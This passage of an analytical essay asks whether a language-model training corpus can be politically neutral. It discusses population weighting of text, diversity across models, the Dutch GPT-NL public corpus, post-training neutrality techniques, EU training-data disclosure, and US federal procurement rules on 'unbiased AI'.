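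In 1995, Connie Rosati raised two further objections, which Norlin (1995) sets out in a review. The first is that a person may not care what her adviser wants. Someone who bluntly points out her friends' faults may have little empathy, while her adviser needs empathy to understand how those friends feel. She may care no more about the adviser's wish to spare them than someone who hates chocolate cares about a chocolate lover's advice. The second is that an adviser who could fully appreciate very different lives might have no settled personality on which to base a preference for one of them.

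Norlin replies that these arguments apply only if "full information" means everything there is to know. A theory could require only what the person is capable of knowing, which keeps the adviser recognisably like her. Rosati makes a related argument, that people may have ideals that conflict with their present motives. Beaulieu responds in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments* by counting those ideals as part of what motivates them.

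The LessWrong post replies to Sobel by replacing the single adviser who lives every life with many versions of the person, each informed in a different way, who vote and bargain over the advice. None of them needs amnesia, and the voting deals with the conflicting voices. But no member can compare all the lives, somebody has to choose the members, and the members might still think the ordinary person better off dead. As crazy88 and the co-author acknowledge, the proposal works better as a way of finding out what is good for someone than as a definition of it.

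That is probably the best available reply. If nearly all informed versions of a person give the same advice, whatever order they learned things in, she has a good reason to take it. If the advice depends on the order, the theory doesn't settle the question. Having lived a life also doesn't make someone the best judge of it. In a comment on the post, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who works on AI risk, points out that a version of him addicted to heroin would recommend heroin.

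### From a person to a corpus

The parallel with a corpus is strongest in how the information is presented. Sobel and Rosati show that "all the information" does not determine what someone will conclude, because her conclusion also depends on the form in which she receives it. Similarly, a decision to train a model on "all the text" leaves open how often each moral argument appears in training.

The parallel is weaker for order, because a developer can shuffle the text within a stage of training, while nobody can live five lives in shuffled fragments. Order still matters between stages, as when Xing and colleagues trained finished models on tweets. As with political views, a corpus can contain both the nun's memoir and the gambler's without combining them into one piece of advice.

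A developer could borrow the reply to Sobel by training several models on the same texts, weighting the texts differently for each model, and comparing the models' moral verdicts. A verdict that appears in all the models does not depend on which of those weightings is used. It could still be wrong if most of the writers made the same mistake.

The parallel fails in two other ways. These theories are about what is good for one person, so even a perfect adviser might recommend something that wrongs someone else. They also start with a person who already cares about things. Learning that the glass contains bleach changes what she wants because she already wanted not to be poisoned. A model at the start of pretraining has no such concerns for the text to correct, so any values it ends up with must come from the text and later training.

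## What can be asked of a corpus instead of neutrality

People can still ask a developer who cannot build a neutral corpus to give every group its proper share of the text, to leave room for other corpora, to correct the model's answers after pretraining, or to publish what she used and why. The United States government has asked for neutrality itself in the models it buys.

### Weighting text by population

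Pollsters who have interviewed too many graduates give each graduate's answers less weight. A developer could do the same with text by dividing the population into groups and weighting each group's text by the group's share of the population divided by its share of the corpus.

Suppose graduates are 30% of a country's adults but wrote 80% of the corpus, and the country is arguing about a new railway.

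| | Share of adults | Share of text | Weight | Text in favour of the railway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graduates | 30% | 80% | 0.375 | 60% |
| Other adults | 70% | 20% | 3.5 | 30% |

Weighting lowers the share of text that supports the railway from 54% (0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 30) to 39% (0.3 × 60 + 0.7 × 30). A token by a non-graduate then counts about nine times as much as one by a graduate.

This works best when the developer knows who wrote the text and nearly everyone in each group writes. If she commissions the writing, or hires people to rate answers in post-training, she can ask them about their age and education. But hardly any web pages show whether the writer has a degree. She could train a classifier to guess, but if graduates wrote 80% of the text, even a classifier that was right about 90% of each group's text would attribute 26% of the text to non-graduates when nearly a third of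 that (8 points) was by graduates. She would also be guessing personal facts about millions of people without asking them.

The method also assumes that, within each group, people who write have the same views as people who don't. Suppose that all the graduates write but only a tenth of the other adults do. Among non-graduates, 30% of those who write support the railway, compared with 50% of those who don't. Support among all adults is then about 52%, and weighting has increased the corpus's error from two percentage points to 13.

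Somebody also has to choose which groups to weight by. Suppose people under 40 are 40% of adults but wrote 75% of the same corpus. Suppose also that 50% of their text supports the railway, compared with 66% of older people's. Weighting by age would raise support from 54% to 60%, while weighting by education lowered it to 39%. The developer could weight by both at once, but the number of groups grows quickly with each added characteristic. Ten characteristics with three values each give 59,049 groups, most of which would have almost no text.

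### Many corpora and many models

A society could have many corpora with different slants instead of trying to make one corpus fair to everybody. Fisher and colleagues call this "neutrality through diversity" and compare it to the press, where a single newspaper may be biased but someone who reads several can form a balanced picture.

They define it mathematically by requiring that the variance of several models' answers to the same question exceed some threshold. This seems too weak to me. If answers are scored from −10 (far left) to 10 (far right), three models that score −9, −5 and −1 have a variance of 10.7, while three that score −3, 0 and 3 have a variance of 6. The first set does better on this measure even though every model in it is on the left. To rule that out, somebody would have to say where the models should be centred, which brings back the problem of choosing a baseline.

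Fisher and colleagues accept that a diverse set of models does not exist yet, since most current ones have a liberal bias. They add that contradictory answers may confuse people, some of the extra models may spread misinformation, and users need to know each model's slant. People also tend to prefer models whose answers match their own views, so someone who could choose from twenty chatbots might use only the one closest to her politics.

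Having more developers also doesn't guarantee more variety. Ceron and colleagues found that four corpora built by different developers leaned the same way on all eight issues they examined. Getting a different slant would probably require different source text.

### The Dutch public corpus

The Netherlands is building a model, GPT-NL, from different text. The research organisation TNO leads the work, and the Ministry of Economic Affairs funds it. *GPT-NL Public Corpus* (van Oort, Brinkkemper et al., 2026) describes the part of the training data that anyone can download. This part contains 36 billion tokens of Dutch, 207 billion of English, 48 billion of German and Danish, and 232 billion of computer code.

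They give reasons for leaving out three sources that most developers use:

- Reddit may contain a lot of discriminatory, offensive or outdated opinions.
- Common Crawl has the same problem. Website owners can also opt out of data mining in ways that its crawler does not check, so the team used only a few pages whose licences it had verified.
- Wikipedia's licence requires people who adapt its text to share the result on the same terms. The law is unclear on whether a model counts as an adaptation, and the team wanted companies to be able to use theirs commercially.

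To replace some of Wikipedia's content, van Oort and colleagues used a program to turn facts from Wikidata, a free database, into Dutch sentences, such as one giving Willem-Alexander's title as Prince of Orange. A language model then rephrased the sentences, but the team admits that the results still fall short of human writing.

The table groups the Dutch collections by type, using the published token counts.

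| Dutch text | Billion tokens | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Municipal council documents | 14.1 | 39% |
| Other government and parliamentary documents | 6.9 | 19% |
| YouTube transcripts, machine-translated into Dutch | 6.2 | 17% |
| Old texts from libraries and archives | 4.1 | 11% |
| Court rulings | 2.3 | 6% |
| Sentences made from Wikidata | 1.3 | 4% |
| Everything else | 1.6 | 4% |

Almost two thirds of the Dutch text comes from councils, ministries, parliament and the courts. The YouTube transcripts are the closest to everyday speech, but the speakers were talking in English or Spanish. A model trained on Dutch only from this corpus would learn how a council words a motion, but it would have very few examples of Dutch people joking or quarrelling.

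This corpus would be a poor choice as the only Dutch corpus, but it is valuable as one of several because, according to van Oort and colleagues, no other pretraining corpus contains these 36 billion tokens. They also concede that it has little recent information about the world. For the full model, they add about 25 billion Dutch tokens under agreements with news publishers and other partners. They will not publish that text, so outsiders cannot read roughly 40% of the model's Dutch training data.

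The team did not apply its rule about harmful content strictly. It kept archives that contain a lot of such content because they record so much Dutch history, but it counted similar content against Reddit. Both decisions are reasonable for a model meant to serve Dutch institutions, but somebody who wanted a model that understands teenagers would have decided differently.

### Correcting the answers

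A developer can leave the corpus alone and change how the finished model answers, which is much cheaper than repeating pretraining. Besides diversity among models, Fisher and colleagues propose seven techniques, four for single answers and three for a model's behaviour as a whole.

| Technique | How it works | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| *Single answers* | | |
| Refusal | The chatbot declines to answer | It may withhold useful facts, such as what a minority's legal rights are |
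| Avoidance | It gives related information instead | Users may be frustrated or read an opinion into it |
| Reasonable pluralism | It presents all the reasonable views | Someone must decide which views are reasonable |
| Output transparency | It gives a slanted answer and labels the slant | The answer may still sway people |
| *The whole model* | | |
| Uniform neutrality | It treats all users and similar topics alike | It cannot tailor its advice |
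| Reflective neutrality | It mirrors each user's own leanings | It may reinforce them |
| System transparency | The developer documents the model's biases | The biases remain |

Even a factual answer can favour a side. If someone asks what share of a budget should go to schools, a chatbot might avoid the question by replying that the current share is 30%. Fisher and colleagues point out that the user may take this as an endorsement of 30%. Refusing to answer can also favour a side, if a chatbot declines to criticise one party's politicians but not the other's.

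Some of the techniques are incompatible. If a socialist and a conservative both ask about rent control, uniform neutrality requires the same answer for both, while reflective neutrality requires different ones. A developer has to choose between them based on whether she cares more about equal treatment or about giving people what they want.

Fisher and colleagues also tested how some models from 2024 and early 2025 handled political opinion questions. OpenAI's GPT-4o presented several views 99% of the time. Meta's Llama 3.3 took a side without labelling it in 8% of its answers, and DeepSeek's R1 did so in 21%. GPT-4o classified all the answers, including its own, and human checkers agreed with a sample of its labels only 75% of the time. Still, the 99% rate suggests developers can get a model to present several views almost every time.

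A chatbot can present several views and still leave out an important one. Suppose a dispute over grazing land has three sides, and the herders' side appears only in a language with little text online. A chatbot trained to be pluralistic would set out the farmers' and the government's cases in a balanced tone. The user would have no sign that anything was missing, and might trust the answer more than one that was openly one-sided. Post-training can change how often a learned view appears in a model's answers, but it can't bring out arguments that were never in the corpus.

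The developer could add the missing text in post-training, or let the chatbot search for it while answering. Van Oort and colleagues favour something like the second approach. They think language models are most useful for interpreting information from databases that people can check, so they worry less about covering every topic in the corpus. But both methods work only if somebody has written down the herders' arguments and the developer knows to look for them.

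### Publishing the contents and the reasons

A developer can also publish what is in her corpus and explain her choices, so that other people can object. Good documentation covers where each collection came from, how large it is, how she filtered it, and what she left out and why. Van Oort and colleagues publish most of this for GPT-NL, along with a risk level for each collection. They generally plan to repeat high-risk collections less often in training. Because they published token counts, anyone can calculate that council documents make up 39% of the Dutch text and argue that this is too much.

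Fisher and colleagues propose a "political nutrition label" for users. It would show a model's leanings on several scales, such as economic and social policy, along with likely causes such as the model's training data. Each country would need its own label, because biases differ between countries. Fisher and colleagues leave open who would decide what goes on the label.

European Union law already requires developers to disclose some information about their training data. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) contains the official form, which the Commission intends as a "common minimal baseline". Developers use it to report the kinds of data and their approximate size, the names of large public datasets, and the web domains from which they collected the most text. They also report whether they used licensed data, users'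 data or synthetic data. Developers of models released since 2 August 2025 must publish a summary straight away, while those with older models have until 2 August 2027, according to datos.gob.es (2025), the Spanish government's open data site.

The summaries OpenAI and Anthropic have published are of limited use for judging a mixture. Both companies chose the top size band, which starts at 10 trillion tokens and could mean 11 trillion or 50 trillion. Even 1% of 10 trillion is 100 billion tokens, nearly three times all the Dutch text in GPT-NL's public corpus. The form doesn't require companies to report mixture weights, so a critic can object that they used Common Crawl but has no figures to argue that they used too many tweets or too few novels.

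Companies have reasons to disclose little, since rivals could copy a good mixture and authors could use the details in a lawsuit. Publishing the share of training tokens that comes from each broad type of text would reveal much less than a full list of sources, and it would answer the question that the current summaries leave open.

Disclosure alone doesn't protect users from a slanted model. Fisher and colleagues cite research in which models influenced people's political decisions even when those people knew the models were biased. Few users will read a table of token counts, so its main readers will be researchers, journalists and other developers.

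### The American order on "unbiased AI"

European law requires developers to describe their training text but does not require it to be neutral. The American executive order of July 2025 does roughly the opposite. The Federal Register published it as *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025). It covers only models that federal agencies buy, which must follow two "Unbiased AI Principles":

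- **Truth-seeking.** Models must answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise "historical accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity", and acknowledge uncertainty.
- **Ideological neutrality.** Models must be nonpartisan and must not manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers must not intentionally put partisan judgements into a model's outputs, unless the user asks for them or can easily find out about them.

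The order justifies this with examples of outputs its supporters want to stop. One AI model changed the race or sex of popes and Vikings in pictures, and another produced an answer saying that a user should not "misgender" someone even to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (Axios, 2025) reports that President Trump said Americans did not want "woke Marxist lunacy" in AI models.

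A better argument for the order is that government chatbots serve people of every party, who pay for them through taxes and may have no alternative. The government, like any buyer, can specify what it wants, and the order does not regulate what companies sell to anyone else. The case for truth-seeking is especially strong. If someone asks for a picture of a typical medieval pope and gets a woman, we can tell the picture is wrong without a neutral baseline.

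The neutrality principle is harder to defend. The order's description of DEI includes "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism", which social scientists study empirically. Someone who asks why two ethnic groups have different loan approval rates should hear about that research and about other explanations. If an agency treated every mention of these ideas as dogma, a model could satisfy the neutrality principle only by giving less truthful answers.

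Neither principle specifies how developers should choose training text. The ban on partisan judgements applies only to intentional ones, so a developer does not break it if a corpus leans left because of which websites were easy to collect. The order also directs officials to let vendors be open about ideological judgements instead, for example by disclosing the system prompt (the standing instructions a chatbot receives before a conversation). To that extent, it is also a disclosure rule, but it does not require vendors to disclose the contents of the corpus.

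### Guidance and contract terms

Officials have since turned the order into purchasing rules. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for much of the federal government, wrote several drafts of a standard contract clause.

| Date | Document | Main demand | Training text |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | White House budget office guidance | Vendors must supply documents about the model | Agencies may ask about it |
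| June 2026 | GSA draft clause | Contractors must ensure that models follow both principles | No partisan judgements through the choice of training data |
| October 2026 | GSA final clause | Reasonable efforts to make answers factual and objective | Covered only by a general duty to train for this |
| October 2026 | Pentagon guidance | Vendors must show that models follow both principles | Buyers choose what to ask |

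The Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) requires agencies to get four things from every vendor: a policy on acceptable use, a summary of the model, system or data, instructions for users, and a way to report biased answers. Agencies can also ask about pretraining and post-training, or request the results of bias tests. The guidance expires in December 2027 unless the office extends it. Hickok (2026), in the online magazine *Lawfare*, criticises it for letting vendors evaluate themselves.

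Of these documents, only the June draft forbade a particular use of the corpus. It barred contractors from intentionally embedding "partisan or ideological judgments" through methods such as "training data selection" (Venable, *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data*, 2026). It would also have required contractors to "ensure" compliance, a stricter standard than the commercial efforts required by a March draft (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*, 2026).

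The Association for Competitive Technology (2026), which represents small software companies, objected that every developer selects training data intentionally, so almost all models would break the rule. This objection resembles the first premise of the argument against neutral samples, but the draft prohibited less than the association claimed. A developer who uses Wikipedia because it is free chooses it intentionally but doesn't embed a partisan judgement.

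The main difficulty is deciding which reasons for including or excluding text are ideological. GPT-NL's builders left out Reddit partly because of its discriminatory opinions, and officials might disagree about whether that was ordinary quality control or an ideological judgement. The association also pointed out that companies often build on models whose weights anyone can download, and cannot check how the original developer chose the text. A coalition of contractors similarly complained that companies that only operate or resell a model generally cannot guarantee its neutrality (quoted in Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*).

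GSA dropped the ban. The final clause, in effect since 19 October 2026, requires contractors to use "reasonable efforts to design, train, and configure" a model to give factual answers and prioritise accuracy and objectivity (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). The government can still test models for bias and "unsolicited ideological content", and can suspend their use at any time. Formal rulemaking, with another round of public comments, is still to come.

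Critics of the earlier drafts were relieved but not fully satisfied. *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* (Will, 2026) quotes Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. She supports testing models for bias but does not know what "unsolicited ideological content" means, and worries that officials could use the phrase to reject companies whose content they dislike. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thinks an administration could still interpret even the demand for objectivity to suit its politics, though he considers the final clause much less open to abuse than the drafts.

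The Pentagon has kept the original language. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reports that a memo of 20 October states that compliance with the White House's directives is mandatory and provides sample contract terms, which buyers can adapt to the risks of each purchase.

The government could answer much of the criticism by describing its tests. Under the June draft, it could have kept its methods secret unless it used the results to act against a contractor. The Association for Competitive Technology asked for a general description of the benchmarks when a contract is signed, which would not reveal the questions. Outsiders could then see, for instance, whether a balanced answer about immigration has to give both parties equal space or follow the weight of the evidence. They could object to that choice, as they can to a published corpus.
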